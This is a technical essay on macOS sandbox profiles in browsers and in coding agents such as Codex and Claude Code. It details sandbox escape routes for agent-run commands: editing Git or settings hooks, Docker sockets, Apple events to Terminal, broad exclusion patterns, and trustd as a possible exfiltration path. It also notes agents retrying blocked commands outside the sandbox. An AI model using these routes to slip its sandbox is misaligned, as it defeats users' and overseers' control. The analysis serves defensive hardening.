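The sandbox profile shared by all Chromium helpers permits access to three Apple services, two for logging and one for looking up user accounts (Chromium, 2017). Helpers that display text can also reach the font services.

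The shared profile also denies access to cfprefsd, the service that reads and writes programs' settings. According to a comment in the profile, if a process can't reach cfprefsd, Apple's library reads the settings files from inside the process, where the profile's file rules apply. Denying access removes a potential confused deputy, and the process can still read the settings it needs.

A program that registers as an application normally gets a serial number from launchservicesd, a LaunchServices daemon, and may abort if it can't get one. *Call SetApplicationIsDaemon() in V2 sandbox* (kerrnel, 2017) solved this with a private Apple function that lets the process continue without a number. The first attempt crashed on test machines running OS X 10.9, and the tests passed after kerrnel reordered the start-up steps. kerrnel's 2017 change also permitted access to `com.apple.lsd.mapdb`. Sesek's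 *Permit renderer access to Mach global-name com.apple.lsd.mapdb* describes this service as giving read access to the LaunchServices database.

### Firefox and launchservicesd

Mozilla began by reviewing the services that Firefox's sandbox profile already permitted. In 2017 it removed several services, for different reasons, from the profile for the content process, the helper that displays pages.

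| Service | What it does | Why Mozilla removed it | Content profile in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ocspd | Checks certificates | Firefox didn't use Apple's certificate-trust functions | Absent |
| configd | Manages system configuration | Firefox didn't appear to use it | Absent |
| appleevents | Coordinates Apple events | Nobody should need to script a content process | Absent |
| iconservices | Makes icons for files and applications | The main process should do this work | Permitted only in processes that show local files |
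| launchservicesd | Registers running applications | Testing found no problems without it | Permitted |

The first and simplest removal was the permission to look up com.apple.ocspd, which Gaynor, in *[mac] remove mach-lookup permissions for com.apple.ocspd*, called "purely extra attack surface". Mozilla tested Firefox without access to configd before removing that access, and planned to do the same for iconservices. Removing access to the Apple events service had the small side benefit of stopping sandbox violations logged by its daemon, according to haik, in *[Mac] Remove com.apple.coreservices.appleevents from the content process sandbox*. The daemon, appleeventsd, is also sandboxed, and had logged the violations when it tried to read a copy of Firefox in the user's home folder.

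Firefox's removal of access to launchservicesd prevented only new connections from content processes. Gaynor, in *Remove access to com.apple.coreservices.launchservicesd from the content process*, reported that local tests showed no breakage, but also that content processes still had active connections to the service. The tests are therefore weaker evidence that content processes can work without it, since Firefox may have passed them by using existing connections.

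#### Why Mozilla needed a second bug

In 2018 haik opened a second bug, *[Mac] Remove access to launchservicesd from the content sandbox*, to investigate removing the remaining access. The bug lists three private Apple functions that "might be needed". `SetApplicationIsDaemon` is the function Chromium had used, `_LSApplicationCheckIn` registers an application with LaunchServices, and `_LSSetApplicationLaunchServicesServerConnectionStatus` appears from its name to control the process's connection to the LaunchServices server. Apple doesn't document private functions and can change them without notice, so relying on them carries some compatibility risk.

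Mozilla had meanwhile been working on the underlying problem. haik, in *[Mac] Start the content sandbox earlier*, explained that content processes used some forbidden services before entering the sandbox and so could still reach them afterwards. Mozilla's solution, which resembled Chromium's, was to have the main process pass the sandbox profile's parameters on the command line, so that a content process could enter its sandbox near the beginning of start-up. In haik's tests, this stopped content processes from connecting to the Dock, to coreservicesd (another system daemon) and to distnoted, which distributes notifications between programs.

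Mozilla twice added an earlier sandbox start to Firefox's code and withdrew it. The first time, an experimental debugging tool failed because it relied on opening a connection before the sandbox started. The second time, haik found an error in how Firefox worked out a file path for the profile, and some start-up tests also became 13 to 16% slower. With the earlier start, Activity Monitor, the Mac's list of running processes, showed content processes as "Not Responding". haik, in *[Mac] With sandbox early startup enabled, content processes become "Not Responding"*, traced this to a missing call that closes the connection to the window server, the system process that draws windows. Mozilla finally turned on the earlier start by default for Firefox 65.

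#### Permissions that came back

Blocking coreservicesd unexpectedly increased memory use. In *17.78% Base Content Resident Unique Memory (osx-10-10) regression*, igoldan reported that the memory unique to a basic content process had risen from 22.6 to 26.6 megabytes. A browser runs many of these processes, so the total increase is larger. haik found that restoring access to coreservicesd brought the figure back down, but did not determine why.

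haik then tried to remove whatever made Firefox contact the service. The first cause was the code that sets the process's name. Without that code, a check on file paths made the connection, and without the check, creating Apple's standard application object did. haik gave up and restored the permission, noting that coreservicesd's own profile lets it read the whole file system and open network connections. Even so, haik considered the earlier start an improvement, because content processes could no longer reach the unsandboxed Dock.

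Firefox's media-decoding process also kept access to launchservicesd, which it needed to set a readable name. When Mozilla started the sandbox earlier in that process, Activity Monitor showed it as "plugin-container", so haik, in *[Mac] Start the RDD sandbox earlier*, explicitly allowed the service. The earlier start still removed the process's access to the window server, coreservicesd and two other services.

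Mozilla's second launchservicesd bug was still open in late 2024. In April 2026 Mozilla's content profile permitted launchservicesd, coreservicesd and `com.apple.lsd.mapdb`. launchservicesd is the only Apple service in the base rules of the profile for utility processes, which do assorted background jobs. The bug reports don't record when or why launchservicesd returned to the content profile, but the process name is a likely reason.

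A hijacked Firefox content process could send messages to launchservicesd and exploit any flaw in it, but it shouldn't be able to open applications by Waisberg's launch route. That route needed lsopen and a different service, `com.apple.coreservices.quarantine-resolver`, and Firefox's deny-default content profile permits neither.

### WebKit's temporary permissions

WebKit, the browser engine in Safari, uses sandbox extensions to permit access to a service only while a process starts. A sandbox extension is a token that adds a specific permission to a process's sandbox, and the process can later give up the token. In October 2020, Apple engineer Per Arne Vollan introduced one for the LaunchServices daemon in *[macOS] Issue temporary sandbox extension to the Launch Services daemon*. The WebContent process, WebKit's equivalent of Firefox's content process, could then connect to the daemon during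 launch without a permanent rule in its profile.

Closing the connection again had a side effect. Fulgham (2021), in *[macOS] Initialize HIToolbox library before entering sandbox* described an older Apple library that later tries to query LaunchServices to check whether it is running in a background application. The query fails, and the library treats the process as a background one. Fulgham considered this harmless, and WebKit's developers decided not to change it.

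WebKit's developers kept tightening the rule for years afterwards. *Block sandbox extension to Launch Services* (Vollan, 2025) blocked the extension in the sandbox profile because the process needs it only during launch. *[macOS] Avoid creating an unused sandbox extension to Launch Services* (Vollan, 2026) stopped WebKit from issuing the extension at all on newer versions of macOS.

Changing the order of start-up was enough to let WebKit's sandbox profile deny access to the LaunchServices database service. WebKit's *[macOS] Deny mach-lookup access to "com.apple.lsd.mapdb" in sandbox* moved the registration step to after the process had loaded the database into memory.

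#### trustd.agent and launchd

In February 2021, Vollan, in *[macOS] Deny mach-lookup to the service 'com.apple.trustd.agent'*, removed another standing permission from the WebContent profile, this one to look up the trustd agent. This service evaluates certificates, which let a program verify a server's identity. Some tools that coding agents run can't make secure connections without it. A reviewer asked whether older systems still needed the rule, and Vollan answered that an extension already covered them. Page processes therefore lost permanent access to the service, but WebKit could still grant them access when they needed it.

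Vollan's 2023 change was much broader because it denied contact with launchd itself. A process that can't contact launchd can't look up new services, even if its profile permits them by name. It can still use its existing connections, so WebKit has to open those beforehand.

WebKit introduced the block gradually, in three changes by Vollan. In October 2022, *Conditionally block access to launchd in sandbox on iOS* added it as an experimental setting on iPhones and iPads. In February 2023, *Block Mach service in sandbox with probability* made it take effect at random, so that any problem would affect only some processes. One to two weeks later, *Block Mach service in all cases* extended it to every case.

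On the Mac, the WebContent process might need to contact Apple's graphics compiler at any time if WebKit's graphics work was not running entirely in a separate process. Blocking launchd would prevent this, so Vollan (2023), in *Enable mach bootstrap sandbox extension on macOS*, left launchd reachable in that configuration. Vollan turned the block on for macOS that April, in *[macOS] Enable blocking of launchd in sandbox*.

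### What a permitted service still exposes

Trimming a sandbox profile can make an attack harder. On iOS, Apple stopped the WebContent process from using graphics hardware directly and gave that work to a separate GPU process with its own sandbox. Beer (2023), writing for Google's Project Zero, analysed an attack used against real targets in which the attackers also had to break into the GPU process, using an additional flaw, CVE-2023-32409. Beer presented this as evidence that the sandbox had improved, but stressed that it was one case.

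But the GPU process also has to reach some services, and Franke, who was also working with Project Zero, began a study of macOS services with that process. Franke read its profile to see which Mach services it permitted. A published list of permitted services is as useful to an attacker choosing a target as it is to a reviewer auditing a sandbox. Franke also used a tool that tests which services a running process can reach.

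Franke chose `com.apple.audio.audiohald`, a service of the audio daemon coreaudiod. The daemon is complex, and the service has a few dozen functions that a client can call. The daemon also controls hardware, which suggested to Franke that it would have elevated rights. Firefox's content processes can reach the service if Firefox isn't handling audio in a separate process.

#### How Franke tested the audio service

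Franke used fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer measured which parts of the code each input reached and kept the inputs that reached new parts.

Franke loaded Apple's audio library into a test program and called the library's message-handling function directly, instead of sending Mach messages to the real daemon. This was faster, and it let the fuzzer measure code coverage, which most tools can't do across two processes. However, the messages skipped the kernel's checks. One promising series of crashes turned out to be false positives because the kernel would have rejected the messages that caused them.

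The fuzzer made little progress until Franke built more knowledge of the service into it. Franke started it with real messages, recorded while changing the Mac's audio settings. Many functions worked only after an earlier message had registered a client, so each test input became a sequence of messages. Most functions also rejected badly formed messages immediately. When Franke held the required fields constant and let the fuzzer vary the rest, coverage rose by 2,000%.

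#### The flaws and their fixes

The main result was CVE-2024-54529, a type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of object as another. A client gives the service an object's number, and six of the service's functions used the object without checking that it was the kind they expected, though other functions did check. The service also checked whether the client's sandbox allowed microphone access, but this didn't prevent the type confusion.

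Franke reported the flaw on 9 October 2024, and Apple fixed it on 11 December in macOS 15.2, 14.7.2 and 13.7.2. According to Apple's notes, the flaw could give an attacker kernel privileges, but Franke found only a way to get the audio daemon's more limited rights. Apple added the missing type check to each affected function. Franke recommended putting it in the shared function that looks up objects, which would also protect functions that Apple writes later. This seems like good advice, because Apple had needed several rounds of fixes to reach the shared code behind its spell checkers.

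Franke also found a double free, an error in which a program frees the same memory twice. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.5* lists it as CVE-2025-31235, with an unexpected system shutdown as its possible effect. Apple (2025) released the fix on 12 May.

A follow-up from Project Zero (2026) showed that Franke had turned the type confusion into a working exploit that took control of coreaudiod on an Intel Mac running macOS 15.0.1. Macs with Apple chips check that certain memory addresses carry a valid signature, so the same technique would need a way to produce those signatures.

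A stricter mach-lookup rule couldn't have blocked the six faulty audio functions while allowing the working ones. A browser can reduce the danger by moving audio out of the process that handles pages, but some process still has to play the sound.

### Why coding agents can't trim as far

When a coding agent runs a developer tool under sandbox-exec, the profile takes effect before the tool starts, so the tool's libraries can't open connections before the restrictions apply. Chromium and Firefox had to rebuild their start-up code to get the same protection.

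Most of the other improvements required changes to the confined program. WebKit reordered its start-up, Chromium called a private function so that it could run without launchservicesd, and Mozilla had the main process handle icons. The maker of a coding agent can't make such changes to a compiler or package manager that someone else wrote. It also can't easily copy WebKit's practice of withdrawing a service after start-up, because it doesn't know when a tool has finished using the service.

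Browser developers also know which program will run in the sandbox, so they can test whether it still works after they remove access to a service. Mozilla could run Firefox's test suite without the service, and WebKit's developers could block launchd in some processes and watch for problems for a week or two. The developer of an agent can test popular tools, but not every private build script that customers use.

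OpenAI drew on Chromium's sandbox profile when writing the one for Codex, but the two profiles confine very different programs. Chromium's shared profile lets a helper run only its own program file, and a coding agent under that restriction couldn't run a compiler.

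## Codex and its short list of permitted services

OpenAI largely kept Chromium's approach of denying everything by default, but Codex's profile, unlike Chromium's, lets a command start any program. Everything the command starts inherits the profile. The list of permitted services is short, partly because OpenAI added some of them only after a developer tool failed without them.

Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an outside analysis of the source code as of 12 February 2026, notes that Codex sandboxes the commands it runs but not itself. The main process does things that a command shouldn't need to do, such as opening a browser for login or storing credentials in the macOS keychain. When the model runs a shell command, the main process builds a sandbox profile and starts the command through sandbox-exec.

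*zerobox-sandboxing*, a published library that closely follows Codex's code, assembles the profile from these parts:

1. A fixed base profile, the same for every command.
2. Rules for the folders the command may read and write.
3. Rules that hide particular files, such as those holding passwords.
4. Network rules, with the services that network access needs.
5. A set of platform defaults, if the user has restricted which files commands may read.

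OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the platform defaults as a "curated macOS platform policy" that keeps common tools working without allowing access to the whole system folder. Someone auditing Codex should read both this policy and the base profile, because either could permit a service.

The base profile lets a command send signals only to processes in the same sandbox. It also allows terminal sessions, which many command-line tools rely on, and lets programs read a fixed list of facts about the hardware and kernel.

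### How a failed user lookup added a service

Many of the exceptions began as bug reports. In August 2025, *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, 2025) reported that Python programs failed when several processes tried to share a lock. The lock uses a semaphore, a kernel object for coordinating processes, and the profile didn't allow semaphores. Hao added one rule to allow them, with a comment marking it as an addition to Chrome's profile. After asking ChatGPT whether the change was safe, Hao thought that it was and asked reviewers to look closely.

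A later failure involved a Mach service. Python has a function that takes a user's numeric ID and returns the account's name, home folder and other details. Under Codex it failed with the error "uid not found", as if the person running the command had no account on the Mac.

On macOS, a daemon called opendirectoryd supplies account records, and system libraries contact it through the service `com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo`. Codex's profile denied that lookup, so the library found no record even though the account existed. Python reported a missing user instead of a sandbox refusal, so a developer would have little reason to suspect the sandbox.

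*allow mach-lookup for com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo* fixed the problem with a rule that permits this one service by its exact name. Its author pointed out that Chrome allows the same service in its renderers, the processes that display web pages, and wrote "so I feel it's fairly safe". This argument is reasonable because renderers are the processes that hostile websites are most likely to take over, so Chromium's developers must have accepted that an attacker could send messages to opendirectoryd. But the daemon could still have flaws.

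The change included a regression test that runs Python under Codex's read-only profile, looks up the current user and checks that the program finishes successfully. The test should fail if someone later removes the rule. It can't show whether the rule exposes anything dangerous, because it makes only a single, legitimate request.

In October 2025, *Update seatbelt policy for java on macOS* (Niset, 2025) loosened the profile again so that Java's tools would run. Niset described the change as the minimum that worked on one machine. This is a sensible way to keep a profile tight, although another machine or version of Java might need more.

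### The services Codex permits

Codex permits some services for every command and others only when the profile includes the network rules. In the table, the always-permitted services come from individual changes to Codex's code, and the six network services come from Agent Safehouse's list.

| Service | What it does | When Codex permits it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| `com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo` | Supplies account records | Always | User lookups failed without it |
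| `com.apple.cfprefsd.daemon` and `com.apple.cfprefsd.agent` | Read and write programs' settings | Always | Apple's libraries read settings through them |
| `com.apple.bsd.dirhelper` | Locates the user's temporary and cache folders | With the network rules | Secure connections use a cache folder |
| `com.apple.SecurityServer` | Provides security functions, including some for certificates | With the network rules | Secure connections |
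| `com.apple.trustd.agent` | Evaluates certificates | With the network rules | Secure connections |
| `com.apple.networkd` | Supports network connections | With the network rules | Network access |
| `com.apple.SystemConfiguration.DNSConfiguration` | Supplies the settings for looking up internet addresses | With the network rules | Finding servers by name |
| `com.apple.SystemConfiguration.configd` | Supplies network settings | With the network rules | Network access |

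Codex differs most clearly from the browsers in permitting access to cfprefsd, the settings service. Chromium's shared profile denies it. Fulgham (2019) proposed removing access from WebKit's page process in *Remove access to 'com.apple.cfprefsd.agent' from the macOS sandbox*, because telemetry, code review and testing had shown that the process didn't use the service. Codex's developers can't make the same check for every tool its users might run.

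Codex's access to cfprefsd also seems to have grown by accident. In February 2026 the base profile had a general rule for reading preferences. *[feat] add seatbelt permission files* then moved that rule into a set of optional permissions with a new default. Its author described the change as backward compatible, but the new default also permitted lookup of cfprefsd and access to its shared memory. Ordinary commands therefore appear to have gained access to the service.

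The profile doesn't let commands change settings. But cfprefsd would do the writing if a command requested a change, so this protection probably depends on cfprefsd checking the caller's permissions as well as on the kernel.

Codex turns network access off by default, so most commands shouldn't be able to reach the network services. In *zerobox-sandboxing*, however, a command also gets these services with the network off if the user has permitted a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same computer, or if the session must use a proxy but has no usable proxy address. In the proxy case, the command can't open a connection but can still send messages to the network services. Codex's own code may well grant access under the same conditions.

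### Automation, accessibility and calendars

In early 2026 OpenAI added optional permissions to Codex for tasks that need other parts of macOS, such as updating a note or reading a calendar.

| Option | What it added to the profile |
|---|---|
| Preferences | Reading settings, or both reading and changing them |
| Automation of every application | Apple events to any application, with lookup of launchservicesd and the Apple events service |
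| Automation of named applications | Apple events to the listed applications, with lookup of the Apple events service |
| Accessibility | Lookup of `com.apple.axserver`, part of the system that lets programs read and operate other applications' windows |
| Calendar | Lookup of `com.apple.CalendarAgent`, which manages calendar data |

Only the preferences option was on by default. Users listed applications by bundle identifier, the name macOS uses for an application internally. Codex copied each identifier into the text of the profile, where a stray quotation mark might have changed the rules, so it discarded identifiers that contained spaces or other unexpected characters.

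Codex checked only the form of the identifier, however, not what the application could do, so a user could list Terminal as easily as Notes. Permission to control Notes exposes the user's notes, while permission to control Terminal lets a sandboxed command run other commands outside the sandbox. TCC might still ask the user for consent, unless the user had already given it to the program that Codex was running in.

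*core/protocol*, a change from March 2026, let Codex request these permissions for individual commands. Codex combined the request with the permissions already in force and kept the broader value of each. If the existing profile allowed control of Calendar and the request was for Notes, the command could control both. If either allowed every application, the command could control them all. This is normal when someone has approved an addition, but it means a narrow request can't reduce a broad permission the session already has.

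### A lookup is not permission to launch

In the first version, permission to automate every application included lookup of launchservicesd, but permission to automate named applications didn't. OpenAI attributed this to an error in the specification and corrected it in a change labelled *fix*, which let commands limited to named applications look up both launchservicesd and the Apple events service. According to the change's description, they needed launchservicesd so that macOS could launch the target application.

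The same change added a test that passes only if lsopen stays denied. The test gives a Python program permission to automate Notes, and the program then uses macOS's sandbox library to check whether it may perform lsopen. If sandbox-exec can't apply the profile, which can happen when the test is already running inside a sandbox, the test ends without checking anything.

The two rules can differ because mach-lookup and lsopen are separate operations. A program may need launchservicesd without needing to open anything. Firefox's helpers, for example, use it to set their names. A profile can permit the lookup and deny lsopen, and a deny-default profile that permits the lookup will deny lsopen unless another rule allows it.

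Even with lsopen denied, a command could still cause a launch, because an Apple event can start its target. The combined rules were meant to let a command start and control Notes without letting it open arbitrary applications. This distinction is useful as long as the user lists only applications that can't run commands themselves.

The test only queries macOS about a permission. It doesn't try to open an application through LaunchServices or send an event to Notes. A more convincing test would do both and confirm that Notes started and an unlisted application didn't.

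### Why OpenAI removed the options

On 27 March 2026, OpenAI merged a change that removed the optional macOS permissions for automation, accessibility and calendar access. It kept only read access to preferences, which every command now gets. bolinfest (2026), in *permissions*, explained that the optional permissions had required extra code for approvals, settings and the user interface to support "a capability we no longer want to expose". When a reviewer suggested putting the preferences rule directly in the base profile, bolinfest said a follow-up change would do so.

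The options had existed for about six weeks at most, since the code that Agent Safehouse examined on 12 February predated them. bolinfest explained the removal mostly in terms of complexity and didn't mention a security flaw. The removal still reduced what a user could accidentally expose, particularly by choosing to allow automation of every application.

Current versions of Codex therefore have no setting that lets sandboxed commands send Apple events. After the change, *codex-core*, the guide to the main part of Codex's code, mentioned only the preferences rule. As of July 2026, OpenAI's *Permissions* describes settings for files and network access but none for automation or individual Mach services.

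OpenAI also says that these settings cover only commands running in the local sandbox. App connectors and Codex's tools for operating a browser or the computer have separate controls. So do MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex may still be able to work with another application through one of these, but the command profile won't limit what it does there.

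### What the profile prevents

The Codex profile should block most of the App Sandbox escapes that researchers found, at least when they begin with a sandboxed command. It denies lsopen, and the services in the table don't include the one Waisberg used to start applications. It has no pattern that permits every spell checker. It also has no Apple events rule, so a command can't send instructions to Terminal or the Finder.

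It is less certain that Codex blocks the services inside Apple's frameworks. A deny-default profile should block them, but the published tests for these changes don't try to connect to one. OpenAI could check this with a test like the one for lsopen, ideally repeated on each new version of macOS.

File rules protect against some delayed escapes. In a writable project, Codex keeps the `.git` and `.codex` folders read-only because `.git` can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and `.codex` can contain Codex's own settings. If a command could edit a hook, the user might later run it outside the sandbox by committing. Other project files carry the same risk, and OpenAI warns users to be careful about letting commands write to build scripts and shell startup files, since other tools may execute them later.

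The permitted services still have to be secure, because any sandboxed command could exploit a missing check or a memory error in opendirectoryd or cfprefsd.

Users can also reintroduce the problem by allowing access to a Unix socket. OpenAI calls this setting "a local escape hatch" and gives Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, as an example of a tool that may need it. A command that can reach Docker's socket can use it to start a container, and the Codex profile doesn't restrict what Docker then does. An auditor who checked only the list of Mach services would miss this.

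### What stops working

In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a developer reported that Mojo crashed whenever it tried to compile or format a program under Codex. Mojo needed to read the sizes of two processor caches, which the sandbox profile didn't allow. The information seems harmless, and adding two names to the profile would have been enough, but the developer found that Codex offered no way to add them.

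Codex has a test mode that runs a chosen program in the sandbox and can record what Seatbelt refuses. This helps when the program's own error is as misleading as Python's error about a missing user. The user still can't grant the missing permission, but can change the tool, let the command run outside the sandbox, or ask OpenAI to change the profile.

Running a command outside the sandbox gives it all the user's ordinary rights, which is too much when a tool needs only one harmless permission. By default, Codex asks a person to approve this. Users can instead choose automatic review, in which another AI agent assesses the request. Under OpenAI's policy, that agent looks for signs such as attempts to steal data or weaken security. The command doesn't run if the review fails or times out. The review can catch an obviously dangerous command, but once a command is approved, the sandbox profile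 no longer limits what it does.

A setting for adding individual rules would avoid some of these approvals, but it would also let users permit services they don't understand. OpenAI's fixed list is the safer default for most people. It works best if OpenAI responds quickly when a tool fails. Otherwise, users who run into the limits will probably get used to approving commands without a sandbox.

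## Claude Code and the cost of allowing Apple events

Unlike Codex, Claude Code still has a setting, allowAppleEvents, that lets sandboxed commands send Apple events. It is off by default. Turning it on fixes several common failures, but also lets a sandboxed command start unsandboxed programs, which Anthropic says "removes code-execution isolation".

### What the sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, it confines the shell commands that Claude runs and the processes they start. On a Mac, it uses Seatbelt through sandbox-runtime, an open-source package from Anthropic. By default, a command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read most of the disk, including files that hold passwords, and it reaches the internet only through a proxy that checks each server's name.

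| Part of Claude Code | In the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | Yes | The Seatbelt profile |
| Built-in tools for files and web pages | No | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Local MCP servers | No | Permission rules for calling their tools, but the server itself has the user's full access |
| Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points | No | Nothing beyond the user's own rights |

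Blocking Apple events in shell commands therefore doesn't stop Claude Code as a whole from controlling applications. For example, if a user installs a local MCP server that edits notes, the sandbox settings don't affect the events the server sends. Similarly, a rule that hides a file from sandboxed commands doesn't hide it from Claude's built-in Read tool.

A sandboxed command that could edit Claude Code's settings could add a hook, which Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. This would be a delayed escape, much like Word's launch agents. The profile prevents it by denying writes to Claude Code's settings files, and to shell startup files and Git hooks in the project folder. To exempt any of these files, users have to turn off file isolation altogether.

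A user can put everything inside one boundary by running the whole Claude Code process under sandbox-runtime. Anthropic says this also covers the file tools, MCP servers and hooks.

### What fails without Apple events

With the default block in place, the "open" command fails with error -600, as do osascript (Apple's command for running scripts that control applications) and tools that open a browser so the user can sign in. As Squires found with System Events, this error gives a developer little reason to suspect the sandbox.

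Browser sign-in may need a local network port as well as Apple events, because many command-line tools open a sign-in page and then listen on a port for the browser to return the result. On a Mac, a sandboxed command can't listen on a port unless the user also turns on the allowLocalBinding setting. That setting lets commands connect to every service listening on the same machine. Anthropic warns that a service without authentication, such as a debugger, could then act for the command outside the sandbox, which is the confused deputy problem through a network port instead of a Mach service.

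When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user gets a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". But if the user has a rule that lets the command run without asking, the retry also runs without asking. A user who allowed every "open" command, assuming the sandbox would contain it, has therefore also allowed it to run outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns these retries off.

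### What allowAppleEvents permits

The setting lets a command launch other applications outside the sandbox without any prompt. It also lets a command send instructions to running applications, including Terminal, but this requires TCC consent, which the user may already have given to their terminal program.

Allowing launches weakens the sandbox more, because nobody has to approve them. Nothing in the setting's name indicates that it allows them. Seatbelt controls launches through a separate operation, lsopen, so the setting probably permits that too.

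Anthropic warns that when "open" runs outside the sandbox, it can launch any file or application, "including one Claude wrote". Anthropic evidently doesn't expect the quarantine attribute to prevent this. But Claude's built-in file tools write from outside the sandbox, so the warning doesn't settle whether macOS quarantines files created under a custom profile.

With allowAppleEvents on, the kernel still applies the file and network rules to the command itself, so the sandbox can catch mistakes, such as a build script that tries to delete files outside the project. It won't contain a hostile command, which can have an unconfined application do what the kernel blocked, including editing the protected settings files.

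Claude Code also has no list of permitted applications like the one in Codex's withdrawn automation options, so a user who only wants to open web pages must permit everything else the setting allows.

The danger is greatest when commands also run without approval, because nobody reviews the command or the launch. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, Claude Code ran sandboxed commands without a permission prompt by default until version 2.1.324 reversed this.

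#### Why a project can't turn it on

Claude Code reads settings from a file inside the project, but it ignores allowAppleEvents there. It accepts that setting only from the user's own settings, settings an organisation deploys, or the command that starts the session.

A project's settings file often comes with code that someone else wrote. If that file could allow Apple events, a hostile repository could weaken the sandbox before Claude ran any of the repository's code. Anthropic gives this reason for a similar restriction on the setting that turns off file isolation. Sandboxed commands also can't write to settings files, so they can't add the permission to the user's own settings.

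### Excluding one command instead

As an alternative, Anthropic suggests adding "open" to excludedCommands, a list of commands that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Each call then goes through the permission flow, so the user normally sees what Claude wants to open. If they approve, the command runs with the user's full access, without file restrictions or the network proxy.

| | allowAppleEvents | Excluding "open" |
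|---|---|---|
| What it affects | Every sandboxed command and its children | Only calls that match the pattern |
| Limits on the command itself | File and network rules still apply | None |
| Approval for a launch | None | The permission flow, for each call |
| A script that runs "open" internally | Works | Still fails |
| Can a project's settings file turn it on? | No | Yes, unless an administrator's or user's settings prevent it |

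Claude Code matches exclusions against the text of the command that Claude sends. If a test suite opens its report in a browser, that text contains only the command that starts the tests, so excluding "open" doesn't help. The user would have to exclude the test command, and then every test would run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns about exclusion patterns like this because Claude can write a script in the project folder and then run it unsandboxed.

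Anthropic calls exclusion "a convenience, not a security boundary", though the matching rules make some accidental exclusions less likely. When Claude chains several commands in one call, the call runs outside the sandbox only if every command matches an exclusion. Changing folders or redirecting output to a file keeps the whole call sandboxed.

The permission flow's protection depends on the user's settings. In Manual mode, a person usually decides whether to run a command, but an existing rule can approve it without a prompt. In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews the command. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager behaviors" before they run, though that figure isn't specific to excluded commands. In the mode that bypasses permissions, an excluded command runs without a prompt unless the user has written a rule that requires one.

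Claude's resistance to prompt injection helps, but Anthropic concludes that defences in the model aren't enough on their own. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. When a command is excluded from the sandbox, the only remaining safeguards are the model's defences and the permission flow.

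Someone who occasionally wants Claude to open a page is better off excluding "open" from the sandbox and approving each call. For unattended work, it is safer to leave Apple events blocked and not exclude any command that can launch applications.

A narrower solution could be to open web pages much as Claude Code handles the clipboard. Sandboxed commands may be unable to reach the clipboard, so Anthropic tells users to have Claude print the text and then copy it with a built-in command, which runs in the main process. Claude Code could similarly show the user a web address and open only that address from the main process. Sign-in tools would need some way to pass the address to Claude Code, but their commands wouldn't need general permission to launch applications.

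### Certificate checks and trustd

Certificates present a similar choice. Some programs check a server's certificate entirely within their own process when they connect over TLS, the standard encryption protocol for web traffic. On macOS, Go programs typically use the system's trustd service instead, according to code comments in Koda, another coding agent.

Claude Code's default profile doesn't permit lookup of `com.apple.trustd.agent`. Go programs such as GitHub's gh, Google's gcloud and the infrastructure tool Terraform may therefore fail to verify a server's certificate, even when the proxy allows access to that server. This failure is safe because the program doesn't send data to a server whose identity it hasn't checked. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a developer guide based on version 0.0.65 of the package, advises developers to deny such programs network access or give them an explicit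 exception, but never to bypass the sandbox silently.

#### When Anthropic recommends the weaker setting

The enableWeakerNetworkIsolation setting permits the lookup. Anthropic recommends it for people who route sandbox traffic through their own inspecting proxy. Such a proxy decrypts each connection and presents a certificate from a private authority, often a company's own. A Go program needs trustd to check whether the Mac trusts that authority.

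Anthropic tells everyone else to exclude the failing tools from the sandbox. Other commands still can't reach trustd, but each excluded tool gets the user's full access and stored credentials, far more than it needs to check a certificate.

Whether to exclude a tool from the sandbox or permit access to trustd depends on the tool. Excluding gh is reasonable if the user trusts it and approves each call. Excluding Terraform is less attractive because it acts on project configuration files that Claude can edit, so Claude may be able to choose what an unconfined program does. Permitting trustd might be the smaller risk for Terraform, though the permission would apply to every sandboxed command.

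#### How data could leave through trustd

Anthropic warns that the setting opens "a potential data exfiltration path through the trust service", but doesn't explain how it would work. Koda has a similar switch, but its comments describe a lower risk. According to them, a small amount of metadata leaks because trustd learns which servers a program is contacting, but the kernel's network rules still limit where data can go.

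Those rules limit the sandboxed command but not trustd, which is a separate process. A profile that Apple published for an older version of trustd gives it its own access to keychains and caches, and lets it look up other services. Checking a certificate can also involve network traffic, for instance to find out whether the issuer has revoked it. The certificate can specify the address to contact, so a hostile command that can choose the certificate may be able to influence where trustd connects and what the request contains. Koda's argument therefore has the same weakness as Apple's 2011 defence of its "no network" profile, and Anthropic's warning is the safer guide. But Anthropic calls the path only potential, so it would be wrong to treat this as a demonstrated escape.

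Koda's switch may have no effect in the published code, because its base profile already allows all Mach operations, which would include looking up trustd.

Claude Code applies the setting to every sandboxed command until someone turns it off, whereas WebKit can grant its page processes access to trustd only when they need it.

### Adding other Mach services

Unlike Codex users, Claude Code users can permit further services by name, using a setting called allowMachLookup. It is meant for tools such as Apple's iOS Simulator, which runs iPhone software on a Mac, and Playwright, which automates browsers. Anthropic warns that the sandbox "doesn't confine what those services do" for the commands that use them.

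The setting accepts patterns as well as exact names. Anthropic's example permits every service whose name begins with `com.apple.CoreSimulator.`, because the simulator needs several. This kind of pattern has the same weakness as the App Sandbox's rule for spell checkers.

This setting also appears to be less protected against hostile projects than allowAppleEvents. Anthropic says Claude Code accepts network settings from any settings file, with three exceptions, and allowMachLookup isn't one of them. Unless their organisation imposes stricter limits on project files, anyone opening an unfamiliar repository should check whether its settings add Mach services, since one line could expose a service that the default profile blocks.

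## Which services agent profiles grant and what each grant exposes

Codex and Claude Code permit few Mach services by default. Several smaller projects also run coding agents under Seatbelt, and their published profiles permit anything from a couple of dozen named services to every service on the Mac. The profiles are worth comparing because their developers wanted to run much the same tools.

### Three levels of access

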